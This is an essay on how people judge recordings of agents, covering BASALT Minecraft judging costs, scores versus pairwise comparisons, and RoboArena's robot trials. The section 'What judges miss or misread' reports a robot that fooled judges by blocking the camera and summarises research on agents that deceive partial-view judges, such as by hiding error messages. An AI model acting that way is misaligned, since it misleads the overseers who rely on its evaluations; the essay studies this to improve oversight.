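In 2021, Shah and colleagues expected judging to cost about $100 per submission. They planned to finish judging two weeks after the 15 October submission deadline, then check the winning entries and announce the results on 12 November.

The cost of the 2021 judging was not published. The 2022 judging cost about 870 dollars for each of the 17 players, or 218 dollars per player per task. Even if the original estimate was for only one task, the 2022 judging cost more than twice as much.

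The schedule also proved too short. Shah and colleagues say in their retrospective that they finished the evaluation and announced the winners only about a week before the competition workshop. According to AIcrowd (2021), the BASALT session was on 9 December, so the teams waited roughly seven weeks for their results. The wait was this long even though there were fewer submissions than expected and the organisers could retrain the top teams' agents without live human feedback. Building new evaluation systems had caused some technical problems, but the organisers advised allowing three months between the submission deadline and the workshop even with better-tested systems.

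The 274 hours of judging in 2022 would take one full-time worker about seven weeks, but 65 people sharing the work would need just over four hours each. Recruiting and testing the judges, fixing the forms and checking the answers take additional time.

The 2021 plan to have teams judge one another shows why quick feedback was hard to provide. Teams were expected to do one or two hours of judging with each submission, which would yield 11 to 22 comparisons across four tasks at the pace of the 2022 workers. Since each comparison involves two agents, that would be enough for one agent to appear about 6 to 11 times per task, compared with about 90 in 2022. AIcrowd offered volunteers one ticket in a 500-dollar lottery for each comparison and reserved paid contractors for the top 50 agents. Two of the five lottery winners belonged to the teams that finished second and third, which suggests that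 the volunteer judging still came largely from competitors.

Delay makes comparisons less useful for developing an agent. A team that changes its training method wants to know that evening whether the change helped, not three months later. Speed is a large part of the appeal of model judges, even if people make the final comparisons.

### A small version

A team can also use the method on its own agents. *Combining Learning from Human Feedback and Knowledge Engineering to Solve Hierarchical Tasks* (Goecks, Waytowich and colleagues, 2022) describes a study of KAIROS, the winning entry of 2021, with 268 evaluations from only 7 people. To find out whether combining learned and hand-written parts had helped, the team compared KAIROS with recordings of human players, an agent trained purely to imitate people, and a version of KAIROS with random movements in place of learned navigation.

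There were ten videos of each kind of player on each task, 160 in all. For each evaluation, the website picked the task, players and videos at random. People then said which player had done the task best, which had been fastest and which had seemed most human-like, so one viewing provided answers for three rankings.

Four players make only six pairs, or 24 over four tasks, so the 268 evaluations average about 11 for each pair on each task, twice as many as in BASALT 2022. At the 2022 price and pace, the evaluations would have cost about $1,300 and taken 24 hours, or about three and a half hours per person.

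| Player | Average rating for doing the task best |
|---|---|
| Human players | 32.56 |
| KAIROS competition agent | 25.49 |
| Version with random navigation | 24.21 |
| Imitation only | 20.30 |

This was enough to show that the KAIROS agent was clearly better than pure imitation and clearly worse than the human players. But its lead over the version with random navigation was only 1.28 points. If the errors on the four tasks are independent, the uncertainty of that difference is about 1.0, so the study provides little evidence that learned navigation helped. Goecks and colleagues describe the lead as 5.3 percent, but a percentage has no clear meaning on a scale without a fixed zero.

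The team also saved effort on the recordings by picking the human videos at random from the competition's demonstrations. As a result, the human players and the agents did not share seeds, although they would in the official competition. The team enlarged the agents' images from 64 by 64 pixels to 512 by 512 to make them easier to see.

The official 2021 evaluation instead ran the game at a higher resolution for the judges and shrank the images before passing them to the agent. AIcrowd warned that this could slightly change what the agent saw, and that training under the same conditions might take two to three times as long. Making videos that people can comfortably watch can therefore increase computing costs as well as judging costs.

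### Attempts that last hours

BASALT attempts last at most 12 minutes, but many tasks that people want agents to do take longer. The cost of judging depends on the length of the recording, not on how long a person would need for the task. A computer agent might take ten minutes to finish work that would take a person a day, while a slow robot might spend an hour folding laundry that a person could fold in ten minutes.

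If each recording lasts one hour, a judge who watches two in turn needs two hours, which costs 30 dollars at 15 dollars an hour, not counting the time to fill in the form. Collecting 3,049 such comparisons would take about 6,100 hours and cost over 91,000 dollars. The money spent in 2022 would pay for about 495 comparisons, fewer than one for each pair of agents on each task.

Faster playback is the simplest way to reduce viewing time. At eight times normal speed, two one-hour recordings take 15 minutes to watch, which is the time the BASALT organisers originally allowed. That speed may be fine for a robot that moves slowly, but a cup's half-second fall would last only about a sixteenth of a second on screen.

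For agents that use a computer, it makes more sense to cut the waiting time from the video. The animated steps in *BrowserArena* and the replays proposed for *CoArena* show how to present a long session to a judge, but not whether people would reach the same verdict after watching the full session.

Highlights depend on who or what selects them. A clip of the finished house may be enough to judge its style, but it won't show that the agent attacked a villager earlier. I would edit both agents' videos by the same rule, such as showing the last two minutes at normal speed and the rest at high speed, and let the judge open the full recording at any point.

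Researchers could test such a rule cheaply on the BASALT recordings. Two people would watch each of 200 pairs of house recordings in full, and a third would watch the shortened version. These 600 answers would cost about 2,900 dollars at the 2022 price, though watching in full might require higher pay. If the third person agreed with the first two about as often as they agreed with each other, the shortened version would be a reasonable substitute for recordings of this length. Hour-long recordings would need their own test, because shortening them would leave out much more.

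## Comparisons against numerical scores

A numerical score needs only one recording, while a comparison needs two. A score can also show how good an agent is on its own, which a ranking cannot, but people find it hard to score consistently.

### Kinds of score

The easiest scores to collect are those computed by a program. Milani and colleagues used one for BEDD's demonstrations, which are recordings of people doing the BASALT tasks. They counted a demonstration as a success if the player ended the game by hand instead of dying or running out of time. By this rule, people succeeded in 93 percent of the cave demonstrations, 98 percent of the waterfall demonstrations, 95 percent of the pen demonstrations and 92 percent of the house demonstrations.

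The rule mostly works for people paid to do the task. But it passes a cave attempt that ended in under two seconds, probably because of a misclick, and fails several players who finished a waterfall and then looked at it until time ran out. It would be useless for agents, because an agent that quit immediately every time would score 100 percent.

Other programmed measures have similar limits. People building a village house click the right mouse button about 180 times, mostly to place blocks, so an agent that never clicks it has not built a house. Milani and colleagues suggest watching such counts during training, but they warn against training an agent to increase them, because they are easy to exploit. For quick experiments, they added a fifth task, obtaining a diamond shovel, in which the game can reward the agent for obtaining each item it needs to make one.

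A program also labeled the judges' written reasons as positive, neutral or negative. About 92 percent of the reasons were positive when a human player was in the pair, 74 percent when GoUp was, and 63 percent when the random agent was. The labels distinguished human players from programs, but the difference between GoUp and the random agent was not statistically significant, even though the judges' votes put those two far apart.

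People can instead mark each recording as a success or a failure, as they did for DeepMind's Standardised Test Suite (2022). Agents took over from replayed moments of earlier interactions between people and received an instruction. DeepMind then ranked the agents by the share of their attempts marked as successes. Starting every agent from the same moments serves much the same purpose as a shared seed in Minecraft.

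A grade can have several levels, as on the 1 to 5 scale of BASALT's provisional leaderboard in 2022. That scale was tied to the random agent, the baseline and a person, which gave the numbers a meaning that "3 out of 5" lacks by itself. Each grade was therefore also a kind of comparison, in which the organiser compared a recording with players they remembered instead of with a second recording.

Such grades could have picked out the winner, GoUp, but could hardly have ordered the eight teams from fourth to eleventh place. If the grades are evenly spaced between the fixed points, GoUp's final rating corresponds to a grade of about 3.2, and those eight teams all fall between 1.9 and 2.2. An average of four whole-number grades, one per task, moves in steps of 0.25. The comparisons did not order the eight teams reliably either, but a provisional leaderboard did not need a reliable order for them.

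A rubric is a list of criteria that someone scores separately and adds up. The six factual questions on BASALT's animal pen form could serve as one, with a point each for leaving the village unharmed, enclosing the space, penning two animals of the same type, penning only that type, adding a gate and building next to a house. An agent that builds a gated pen next to a house but catches no animals gets four points, as does one that pens two cows far from any house, without a gate. An agent that stands still gets one point for not harming the village.

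Whoever writes the rubric has to decide whether the animals matter more than the gate. In a comparison, each judge decides this while looking at the two pens. This is more flexible, but the weights are unstated and may differ between judges.

### The case for each

Milani and colleagues prefer comparisons to separate scores because it is unclear what score an agent should get for finishing part of a task, and because it is hard to make scores mean the same thing for different agents.

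Suppose two judges agree that house A is better than house B, but one judge is more lenient. The lenient judge would give A a 5 and B a 4, and the strict judge would give A a 3 and B a 2. If the lenient judge scores only B and the strict judge scores only A, B gets the higher score, 4 to 3. A comparison avoids this because the same person looks at both houses. Having the same person score both houses would also avoid it, and would take about as long.

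Scores also can't distinguish between videos that both get the highest or lowest score. Two excellent houses may both get 5, and two failed attempts may both get 0, though a judge might easily prefer one of each pair.

A score's main advantage is that it describes an agent without reference to other agents. If a robot clears the table in 40 percent of attempts, the owner knows how often to expect it to fail. The owner can't learn this from a 90 percent win rate against other robots, because a robot could have that win rate whether it always clears the table or never does.

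A team can also compare this year's success rate with last year's without running the old agents again, provided the tasks and the standard of success have stayed the same. But standards can drift. A house that impressed judges in 2022 might seem poor to people who have since watched better builders.

Scoring also takes fewer viewings than comparison when only one agent is new. A new BASALT agent produces 40 recordings, ten on each of four tasks. Scoring each recording nine times takes 360 viewings. Comparing each recording nine times with recordings of known players takes 720, because half the viewings are of players whose ratings are already established. This advantage disappears when all the agents are new, because both recordings in a pair then provide evidence about a new agent.

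### What a success mark hides

In BASALT's 2022 data, marks for task success don't show all of an agent's faults and strengths. GoUp is nearly as good as people at making waterfalls by those marks, but the judges put it further behind them on location, photograph, movement and human-likeness.

GoUp often failed to find a cave, but the judges' answers suggest that it was reasonably good at searching and at reaching places where caves were likely. Milani and colleagues therefore suspect that its cave detector limited its performance. A team that saw only the low success rate might have spent its time improving the agent's movement.

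The overall vote would not have shown this either. The useful detail came from asking about several aspects of the attempt, and an organiser could also have asked for a grade on each. With comparisons, the organisers did not have to define what a grade of 4 for cave searching would mean.

The factual questions, such as whether the player made a waterfall, also produced about nine success marks per recording with little extra work. Someone could use the released data to check how often judges agreed on these facts, which would be easier than measuring agreement on the few repeated comparisons.

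### When comparing gives the better estimate

*When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) used Amazon Mechanical Turk to test the argument that scores must contain at least as much information as comparisons. The argument is that two scores show which recording is rated higher, but the scores can't be recovered from knowing only which recording won. The lead author is Nihar Shah, not the Rohin Shah who organised BASALT.

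Researchers ran seven experiments with 100 workers each, randomly assigning workers either to give numbers or to compare pairs of the same items. In one task, workers either estimated the distance between two cities or said which of two distances was longer. To measure both groups' errors the same way, the researchers turned the numbers into comparisons by checking which of two consecutive answers was higher, and counted a tie as half an error.

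| Task | Error, comparing | Error, scoring | Median time, comparing | Median time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate advertising taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Estimate areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Count spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Estimate people's ages | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Estimate distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
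| Identify the pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Rate relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |

For taglines and search results there was no correct answer, so those two rows show how often workers disagreed with one another.

Comparisons had lower error than numerical scores in all seven tasks. Nihar Shah and colleagues conclude that people do not compare two things by first giving each a number. If they did, asking for those numbers would be at least as accurate as asking for a comparison. For example, someone may not know how many miles separate two cities but still know that another pair is further apart.

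The time saved matters less for recordings of agents, because a worker can take in two photographs at a glance but needs twice as long to watch two five-minute videos as one. Workers who compared pairs presumably also gave fewer answers, which would explain part of the saving.

A lower error rate does not settle the matter, because each comparison gives only a winner, while a score also indicates how far apart two items are. Nihar Shah and colleagues therefore modelled the two methods. In their model, a score is an item's true quality plus a random error with standard deviation $\sigma_c$. A comparison takes the true difference between two items, adds a random error with standard deviation $\sigma_o$, and reports which item comes out ahead. With $n$ answers spread evenly over $d$ items, the average squared error for each item under the best method of estimation is

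$$\text{scoring: } \frac{d\,\sigma_c^2}{n}, \qquad \text{comparing: between } 0.0008\,\kappa\,\frac{d\,\sigma_o^2}{n} \text{ and } \frac{5}{\kappa^2}\,\frac{d\,\sigma_o^2}{n}$$

These are worst-case errors over all possible sets of true qualities, for large enough $n$. Here $\kappa = \Phi(2B/\sigma_o)\,(1-\Phi(2B/\sigma_o))$, where $\Phi$ is the same as in the TrueSkill update and $B$ is the furthest any item's quality can be from the average. If the items are very far apart, $\kappa$ is small and the upper limit on the error from comparisons is large, because one-sided results reveal little about the size of a gap.

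The errors from comparisons and from numerical scores shrink in the same way as answers are added, and grow in the same way with more items. The choice between the two methods therefore depends on how noisy a single answer is.

The two limits for comparing are so far apart that the formulas determine which method is better only in extreme cases. If qualities lie between −1 and 1 and $\sigma_o$ is 1, then $\kappa$ is about 0.022. Comparing is then certain to be better only if a score has at least about 100 times as much noise as a comparison, and scoring is certain to be better only if a score has less than about 1/240 as much noise as a comparison. Nearly all practical cases fall between these two ratios.

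A simpler calculation gives a more useful threshold. Take two agents of nearly equal strength and a judge who watches one recording of each. If the judge scores both, the difference between the scores has a variance of $2\sigma_c^2$, so the pair of scores carries $1/(2\sigma_c^2)$ units of statistical information about the gap between the agents. If the judge compares them instead, the answer carries $2/(\pi\sigma_o^2)$ units. Comparing is better when

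$$\sigma_o < \sqrt{4/\pi}\;\sigma_c \approx 1.13\,\sigma_c$$

A judge who compares by silently scoring both recordings has $\sigma_o = \sqrt{2}\,\sigma_c$, or about $1.41\,\sigma_c$. The comparison then carries 64 percent as much information as the two scores. Looking at the recordings together has to reduce the error by at least 20 percent to make up for the lost detail.

In the age experiment, people made fewer errors when comparing photographs (13 percent) than when scoring them (17 percent), but scores may still have been more informative for the same number of photographs viewed. If all the age gaps were the same size, these error rates would mean that comparing reduced the noise by about 15 percent, which is too little to make it the more informative method. The same rough calculation gives a reduction of about 40 percent for piano notes, which clearly favours comparing.

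Nihar Shah and colleagues also tested the two methods on three of the tasks with known correct answers. In each of 100 repetitions, they picked five workers who had scored the items and five who had compared them, then estimated the items' values from each group's answers. They averaged the results over all the repetitions.

| Task | Squared error, comparing | Squared error, scoring | Rank correlation, comparing | Rank correlation, scoring |
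|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling mistakes | 0.358 | 0.350 | 0.277 | 0.129 |
| City distances | 0.168 | 0.330 | 0.547 | 0.085 |
| Piano notes | 0.444 | 0.508 | 0.513 | 0.304 |

The rank correlation (Kendall's tau) is 1 when the estimated order is entirely correct and about 0 when it is no better than chance. Comparing items gave a better order than scoring them in all three tasks. Scoring had the smaller squared error for spelling mistakes, but only by 0.008. The standard deviations across repetitions were 0.122 and 0.207, so this result is better described as a tie.

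Before measuring the squared error, the researchers had to rescale each set of estimates to run from −1 to 1, because comparisons have no fixed scale. Scores therefore got no credit for showing the actual number of spelling mistakes or miles, which is often the reason for asking for a number.

Nihar Shah and colleagues advise trying both methods on a few items with known answers and measuring the noise before choosing. Open-ended tasks have no known answers, but an organiser could have several judges score and compare the same fifty pairs of recordings, then check whether the scores or the comparisons are more consistent. This would be a weaker test than one with known answers, because consistent judges may still share a mistake.

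*The Benefits of Diversity* (2026) reports that most published studies favour comparisons over numerical scores, and names a 2019 paper by Wang and Shah as the only exception its authors know of. It argues that scores are too plentiful to discard, and proposes models that learn from both.

### How the choice of pairs matters

Scores all refer to the same scale, so it does not matter which recordings a judge sees together. With comparisons, the choice of pairs affects how accurate the ratings are, and Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015) worked out how in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*.

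Suppose organisers have 17 agents and a fixed number of comparisons. They could spread the comparisons evenly over all pairs, compare every agent only with one reference agent, or arrange the agents in a chain and compare each only with its neighbours. If judges report the size of each difference, always with the same amount of noise, the average squared error with a single reference agent is about 1.9 times that of an even spread. With a chain, it is 6 times that of an even spread, because errors add up along the chain. Nihar Shah and colleagues conjecture that the same pattern holds when judges only say which agent did better.

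Adaptive pairing tends to match agents of similar strength, so the comparisons come closer to forming a chain. This is another reason to reserve some comparisons for agents that are far apart in strength.

The model in which judges report differences also suggests a compromise between scoring and comparing. A judge could watch two recordings and say how much better one is, on a scale from, say, "slightly" to "far". If this answer were as precise as a plain comparison, it would carry about 57 percent more information about two closely matched agents. But judges would have to agree on what "slightly" means, so part of the problem of a shared scale would return.

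### Robots with both a score and a preference

*RoboArena* provides the best recent evidence on how preferences and scores relate for agents, because its evaluators gave both for every pair of attempts. Each robot was the same type of arm, with a two-fingered gripper and several cameras, on a mobile table. Evaluators at seven universities tested seven policies that could follow written instructions in places that were not in their training data.

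*RoboArena* reports 612 trials, each comparing two policies. To keep the trials blind, a central server gave the evaluator only the network addresses of the servers running the policies. The evaluator arranged some objects, wrote an instruction and ran the policies one after the other. The evaluator then gave each policy a progress score from 0 to 100, stated a preference between the two, and wrote an explanation.

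To check the resulting ranking, the researchers compared it with a better reference ranking. After each trial, they asked the evaluator to run and score the other five policies on the same task. This gave seven attempts at each of 612 tasks, or 4,284 attempts in total. The reference ranking orders the policies by their average progress score over all of these attempts.

The researchers also included a conventional evaluation from earlier work, which had tested each policy in 44 attempts at 17 standard tasks. They measured how closely each method agreed with the reference using the ordinary correlation between the two sets of results and the mean maximum rank violation, which penalises a method more for reversing two policies that are far apart than for reversing two that are close.

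The paired trials agreed with the reference significantly better than the conventional evaluation did. This held whether the researchers fitted the preferences with Elo, Bradley-Terry or their own model, which allows for differences between tasks and did best. The conventional evaluation used 308 attempts over the seven policies, while the paired trials used 1,224, so part of the advantage could have come from more data. But in random subsets of the trials, about 100 pairs, or 200 attempts, were enough for a good ranking.

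The result does not show that preferences are better than scores, because the reference is itself an average of progress scores. If evaluators preferred a policy for a good reason that the progress score missed, that would count as an error. The researchers then ranked the policies by average progress score in the paired trials alone. This ranking also agreed well with the reference, as expected, because those scores make up two-sevenths of it.

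The comparison with conventional evaluation has a similar weakness. The reference and the paired trials both use the evaluators' own 612 tasks, in the same rooms and with the same people judging. The conventional evaluation used 17 other, standard tasks, which were unlikely to predict the average over those 612 as well as trials on the tasks themselves. The experiment therefore supports testing general-purpose robots on many varied tasks, which is the conclusion the researchers emphasise, but it provides little evidence about whether to ask for a preference or a number once the tasks have been chosen.

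The evaluators ran and judged the trials in person, but the system also uploads a video of every attempt, so other people could compare the recordings. Checking their answers against the evaluators' preferences would show how much a judge misses by watching a video, and whether a ranking from recordings would have been as good as the in-person one.

### Where preferences and scores differed

In 11 percent of *RoboArena*'s trials, or about 67 of the 612, the preference did not match the progress scores. Either the evaluator gave both policies the same score but preferred one, or preferred the policy with the lower score. The published examples are all of equal scores:

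- Both policies moved a computer mouse as instructed. One did it at the first attempt, while the other dropped the mouse too early and had to pick it up again.
- Both policies took an object out of a bowl and earned full marks. The evaluator preferred the one that put it on the table beside the bowl, as a person would.
- Both policies picked up a cup that they should have pushed, and put it down on the table. One then returned to its starting position, while the other kept grabbing the cup.
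- Neither policy managed to put a cloth on a screwdriver. One at least left the cloth close to a banana, while the other did not get it near either object.

In the mouse and bowl examples, the score could not reward doing the task smoothly because the scale stops at 100. In the cup example, the score missed a problem that came after the policy had made its furthest progress. *RoboArena* bases the score on that furthest progress, so a robot could still score 100 if it finished the task and then knocked everything over.

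The banana example is harder to defend. The instruction was about a screwdriver, and the evaluator did not clearly explain why being near a banana is better. The evaluator had to find some difference between two failures and may have picked one that did not matter. Evaluators also preferred policies that moved quickly or confidently, which is useful in a kitchen only if the policy is also reliable.

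The 89 percent agreement may overstate how similar the two measures are. The same person gave both answers minutes apart and would have noticed that preferring the policy with the lower score would look odd. A fairer test would be to collect scores from one group of people and preferences from another on the same recordings.

The researchers recommend reporting both rankings. Their data would also allow a third, based on the difference between the two policies' progress scores in each trial. With a plain average, harder tasks or a stricter evaluator can lower a policy's score by chance. Subtracting one score from the other removes most of this effect, because the same person evaluated both policies on the same task. It also preserves the size of the difference, which a preference does not record.

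### An agent that wins narrowly and loses badly

Preferences and scores can rank two agents in opposite orders even when the judge makes no mistakes. For example, a judge who watches two robots attempt ten tasks might prefer one robot on most of the tasks but give the other a higher average progress score.

| | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Progress on each of eight tasks | 82 | 80 |
| Progress on each of the other two | 0 | 80 |
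| Average progress | 65.6 | 80 |
| Comparisons won | 8 | 2 |

Robot A wins 80 percent of its comparisons with Robot B, so a Bradley-Terry model puts it well ahead, even though Robot B has the higher average score. The two methods disagree because a comparison counts as one win whether the losing robot was barely worse or broke down completely.

The average score is the better guide for a robot that carries dishes, because nobody wants one that fails completely a fifth of the time. Occasional failures matter much less when a program draws ten pictures and the user keeps one.

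The result also depends on when judges call a draw. A judge who sees no real difference between 80 and 82 would call eight draws, and robot B would win the other two comparisons. Either robot can therefore come first on the same recordings. In *BrowserArena*, repeat judges disagreed with the original participants only when a tie was involved, so judges are quite likely to differ in this way. Organisers should at least tell judges how large a difference must be before they choose a winner.

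### A pool in which every agent fails

Suppose three agents try to build a village house and all fail. Agent A lays a few blocks in a row, agent B walks around the village, and agent C stands still. Judges prefer A to B 90 percent of the time, and B to C just as often. A Bradley-Terry model gives A, B and C ratings of 2.2, 0 and −2.2.

Three agents with a success rate of zero could get exactly the same ratings as three expert builders with a success rate of perhaps 100 percent. This would happen if, within each group, the best beat the second 90 percent of the time and the second beat the third equally often.

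The comparisons are more useful to the team that built agent A. The agent's success rate may stay at zero for months while it learns to reach the right spot, lay blocks and put up a wall, but comparisons with earlier versions can show each of these improvements. Someone deciding whether to use the agent needs the success rate, and a first place in the ranking would badly mislead them.

Adding an expert human to the pool reduces the problem, but asking the judge whether each player completed the task is even simpler. BASALT's forms for the cave and waterfall tasks asked this, but the only factual question on the house form was whether the player had harmed the village. Judges also said whose structure looked most like a house, so the 2022 data can show which agent came closest to building one, but not how many agents built one. Asking whether each player had built a house would have taken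 a few seconds, because the judge had already watched both recordings.

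## What judges miss or misread

Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind used people's choices between short video clips to train a simulated robot to grasp objects. The robot instead learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it (OpenAI, *Learning from human preferences*, 2017).

A hundred judges watching through that camera would probably have agreed, wrongly, that the hand was holding the object. Agreement shows only that judges respond to a recording in the same way, which they also do when the same thing misleads them.

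Adding judges helps when their mistakes are random. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10 percent of the time, however large the difference between two clips. A judge would then choose a much worse clip about 5 percent of the time, and a few more judges would outvote the mistake. But if a misleading camera angle makes each judge choose the wrong agent 70 percent of the time, adding judges makes the result worse, and a majority of eleven will choose the wrong agent 92 percent of the time.

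### Judging from a partial view

OpenAI dealt with the false grasp by adding thick white lines to the scene to make depth easier to estimate. This worked because the researchers had noticed the trick and knew which fact the judges were missing. The judges had little chance to notice it if they worked at the pace Christiano and colleagues report, three to five seconds per comparison.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, give a general account of judging from a partial view. They study training, but their model of the judge applies equally to evaluation. Let $s$ stand for everything that happens in an attempt, $G(s)$ for its true value, and $o$ for what the judge sees. The judge doesn't know $s$, so the judge forms a belief $B(s \mid o)$ about what probably happened and values the recording accordingly:

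$$V(o) = \sum_s B(s \mid o)\,G(s), \qquad P(o \text{ beats } o') = g\big(\beta\,(V(o) - V(o'))\big)$$

Here $g$ is the same function as in the Bradley-Terry model, and $\beta$ describes how consistently the judge picks the recording that looks better. The true values affect the answers only through $V$, so a ranking built from the answers measures how good the attempts look, no matter how many answers it uses.

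Suppose two Minecraft agents each finish an animal pen. Agent A does no harm, and its attempt is worth 10. Agent B leaves a gate open and the village's animals escape, so its attempt is worth 4. The recordings look alike, and the judge believes there is an 80 percent chance that nothing went wrong off screen. The judge therefore values both at $0.8 \times 10 + 0.2 \times 4 = 8.8$, which is 4.8 too high for B and 1.2 too low for A. If A takes a few extra seconds to go back and close the gate, a judge who likes speed will prefer B.

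Lang and colleagues average these two kinds of error over all of an agent's attempts. With $\bar{E}^+$ for the average overestimate and $\bar{E}^-$ for the average underestimate,

$$\text{apparent value} - \text{true value} = \bar{E}^+ - \bar{E}^-$$

Suppose one agent looks best but another is best. The first has a higher apparent value and a lower true value than the second, so the gap between the two values must be larger for it. Judges must therefore overestimate it more, underestimate it less, or both. Lang and colleagues call the extra overestimation "deceptive inflation". They call it "overjustification" when an agent gives up real value to make good work more visible. For example, an agent overjustifies if it spends so long showing the walls of its house that it has no time left to build the roof.

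A judge who knew exactly how an agent tends to behave could correct for what the recording leaves out. BASALT labels agents anonymously, so judges can't learn, for example, that a particular agent often leaves gates open.

The evidence for the theory comes mostly from small software tasks and a simulated judge who read a log of the agent's work. In one task the agent could hide error messages, and a judge who trusted an empty log too much rewarded it for doing so. Lang and colleagues changed the training to account for what the judge couldn't see. This produced the behaviour that was actually best in three of four cases, though they attributed one of those successes to luck. Ordinary training produced it in none. The method also requires an exact description of what the judge believes, which is unrealistic for a real person.

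Two 2024 studies have been cited as empirical evidence that similar deception emerges when people judge with limited information or time. Both concern language models, so they are only indirect evidence about videos. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) develops the theory of what judges believe, but it seems no one has published a test of that theory with people watching recordings of agents.

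The practical remedy is to show judges more information. *ROOT* (2026), which trains simulated robots to move in ways that a user describes, gives its model judges views from the left, the right and above, together with facts from the simulator. It also reports measurements of the robot's state alongside their ratings, because a movement can look plausible while the robot makes contact in the wrong pattern. Its human raters, who get a description and a pair of videos, would presumably benefit from the simulator's facts too, since people can't easily see when each foot of a cantering robot touches the ground.

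BASALT's organisers could have done something similar with an overhead view and a list of the blocks each agent broke. The ban on using the game's internals applied to the teams' agents, and the software that recorded the 2021 human demonstrations already saved the player's health and inventory at every step. A log is also incomplete, because someone has to choose what to record, but judges can use it to answer factual questions that they couldn't answer by watching the videos, however carefully.

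### Harm and failure that the recording leaves out

In the BASALT village tasks, the agent controls the camera and decides when to stop. It can harm the village off camera, or start something that goes wrong after the video ends. Either can make the recording look better than the work, even if the agent didn't intend it.

Milani and colleagues asked judges directly whether each player had harmed the village. The form had one box to tick for each player, so an empty box could mean either that the judge saw that the village was unharmed or that the judge saw too little of it to know. A "could not tell" option would separate the two. Milani and colleagues do not report checking these answers against the state of the game, so it is unknown how much harm the judges missed.

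Comparing the village before and after each attempt would catch most lasting damage. The organisers could save both states and have a program list the missing blocks, animals and villagers. A person would still have to decide which changes were harmful, because the rules allow players to reshape the ground. GoUp, the winning agent of 2022, dug or placed blocks when the ground was not flat enough for its house.

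Judges can also miss harm that is on screen but brief. Suppose each of three judges independently has a 50 percent chance of noticing an agent hit a villager. At least one judge will notice it 87.5 percent of the time, but a majority will notice it only 50 percent of the time. Majority voting is reasonable for choosing the better house, but for harm it makes more sense to watch the recording again if even one judge reports it. If the attack happened off screen, adding judges will not help.

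Judges miss some failures because they didn't happen in the recorded attempts. A robot that drops a glass in one attempt out of twenty has a 60 percent chance of making ten recordings without dropping one. In *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates* (2026), 13 participants wanted to know the robot's real success rate or see it fail at the requested task, and 8 wanted to watch it attempt the task repeatedly. A pair of videos showing one attempt each provides none of this. Organisers could add a short reel of each agent's worst moments, provided they use the same rule to select the clips for every agent.

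The study also had people in a university lobby watch a robot repeatedly try to put cans on a shelf. People watching in person can see how a robot's behaviour affects its surroundings, which may change what they think of it. For a household robot, it would be worth having at least some judges watch in person.

### Speed, smoothness and order

Style is sometimes part of doing a task well. For example, someone who shares a kitchen with a robot may have good reason to prefer smooth movements. But judges can make mistakes when they take style as a sign that the agent succeeded and don't check whether it did.

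The best evidence on robots comes from *RoboArena*, where evaluators sometimes gave two policies the same progress score but preferred the one that moved more quickly or confidently. They may have been right, since some preferences about movement are hard to score. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) gives the example of a car that must reach a goal without hitting obstacles. A programmer can easily reward both aims, but will struggle to specify directly that the car should keep to a safe speed and choose a path that slows it as little as possible.

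An experiment could separate style from success by replaying the same successful grasp in a simulator, once smoothly and once with pauses, and pairing each version with the same opponent. Any difference in the votes would be due to the pauses. The released BASALT answers are less suitable because they would show whether the player that seemed more human-like usually won the overall vote, but not why. A judge who already prefers one player may also see it as more human.

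The human-likeness question is also vague. Milani and colleagues ask whether "human-like" should mean resembling a novice, resembling an expert, or acting as if physically present in the world. A novice Minecraft player gets lost and misplaces blocks, so an agent could become more human-like in the first sense by getting worse at the task.

The wording of the main question also affects how much style counts. *MIND-V* (2025), which presents a system that generates videos of robots at work, asked 30 people to pick the best video overall, based on following the instruction, plausible physics and freedom from visual faults such as flickering. A video could therefore win by looking cleaner even if the robot in it did the task less well. That question suits a test of generated videos, but a test of agents should have a separate question about appearance. *ROOT* asks raters which video better matches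 the requested behaviour.

Judges may also favour the video on one side of the screen. *MIND-V* shuffles the display order and hides the names of the methods to counter position and brand bias, and *ROOT* likewise randomises the order and labels the videos A and B. Random placement keeps a preference for the left from helping any particular agent. The preference still adds noise, which the rating model can reduce by including it:

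$$P(\text{left beats right}) = g(\theta_{\text{left}} - \theta_{\text{right}} + \gamma)$$

If $\gamma$ is 0.1, the left player wins 52.5 percent of decisive comparisons between equal agents. The released BASALT answers record which side each judge chose, so researchers could use them to estimate $\gamma$. If the site assigned sides at random, a judge without a side preference would choose each side half the time. With 1,914 decisive answers, a left share below about 47.8 percent or above 52.2 percent would be evidence of bias.

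When people see two agents one after the other, their judgments may depend on the order rather than on which side each agent appears. In *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)* (2025), participants rated a cute robot and a plain one. The overall ratings averaged 3.86 for the robot they saw first and 3.35 for the second. These averages are consistent with a group of only 14 people, so the difference may be due to chance, and ratings of robots are only indirect evidence about how people compare videos.

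The cuteness ratings changed with viewing order in a different way. The cute robot scored 4.29 when participants saw it second and 3.71 when they saw it first, while the plain robot scored 2.43 when seen second and 3.14 when seen first. People seem to have rated the second robot by contrast with the first. This effect would exaggerate the gap between two agents without changing which one wins, so it is a bigger problem when judges are asked how much better one agent is than when they only choose between the two.

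Requiring judges to give written reasons for their answers helps against inattention. Jangir and colleagues did this to keep their judges engaged, and found that it made the answers more accurate. But an attentive judge can still be wrong about something the video doesn't show, and would give a sincere reason for the wrong answer.

### Developers who aim at the judges

Once a ranking matters, developers have a reason to work on whatever the judges reward. BASALT's organisers, Shah and colleagues, accepted this and wrote that teams should optimise for how the judges would see their agents, even where the organisers cared about something else. In a contest this is a fair reply to complaints of bias, because the judges decide who wins.

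The organisers, Shah and colleagues, also had a purpose that the judges couldn't see. They wanted general techniques for learning from people, and hoped that scoring all four tasks together would discourage teams from hand-coding a solution to each. GoUp won in 2022 with a good deal of hand-coding. The team noticed that in every task the agent walks around, finds a target and then acts on it. It used trained models for walking and for recognising caves, animals and flat ground, and scripted much of the rest, including fixed routines for building a house's pillars, walls and doors.

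The judges reasonably preferred GoUp's houses, which were real houses in the game. But a video of a house doesn't show whether a script or a learned skill built it, or whether the method would help with a fifth task.
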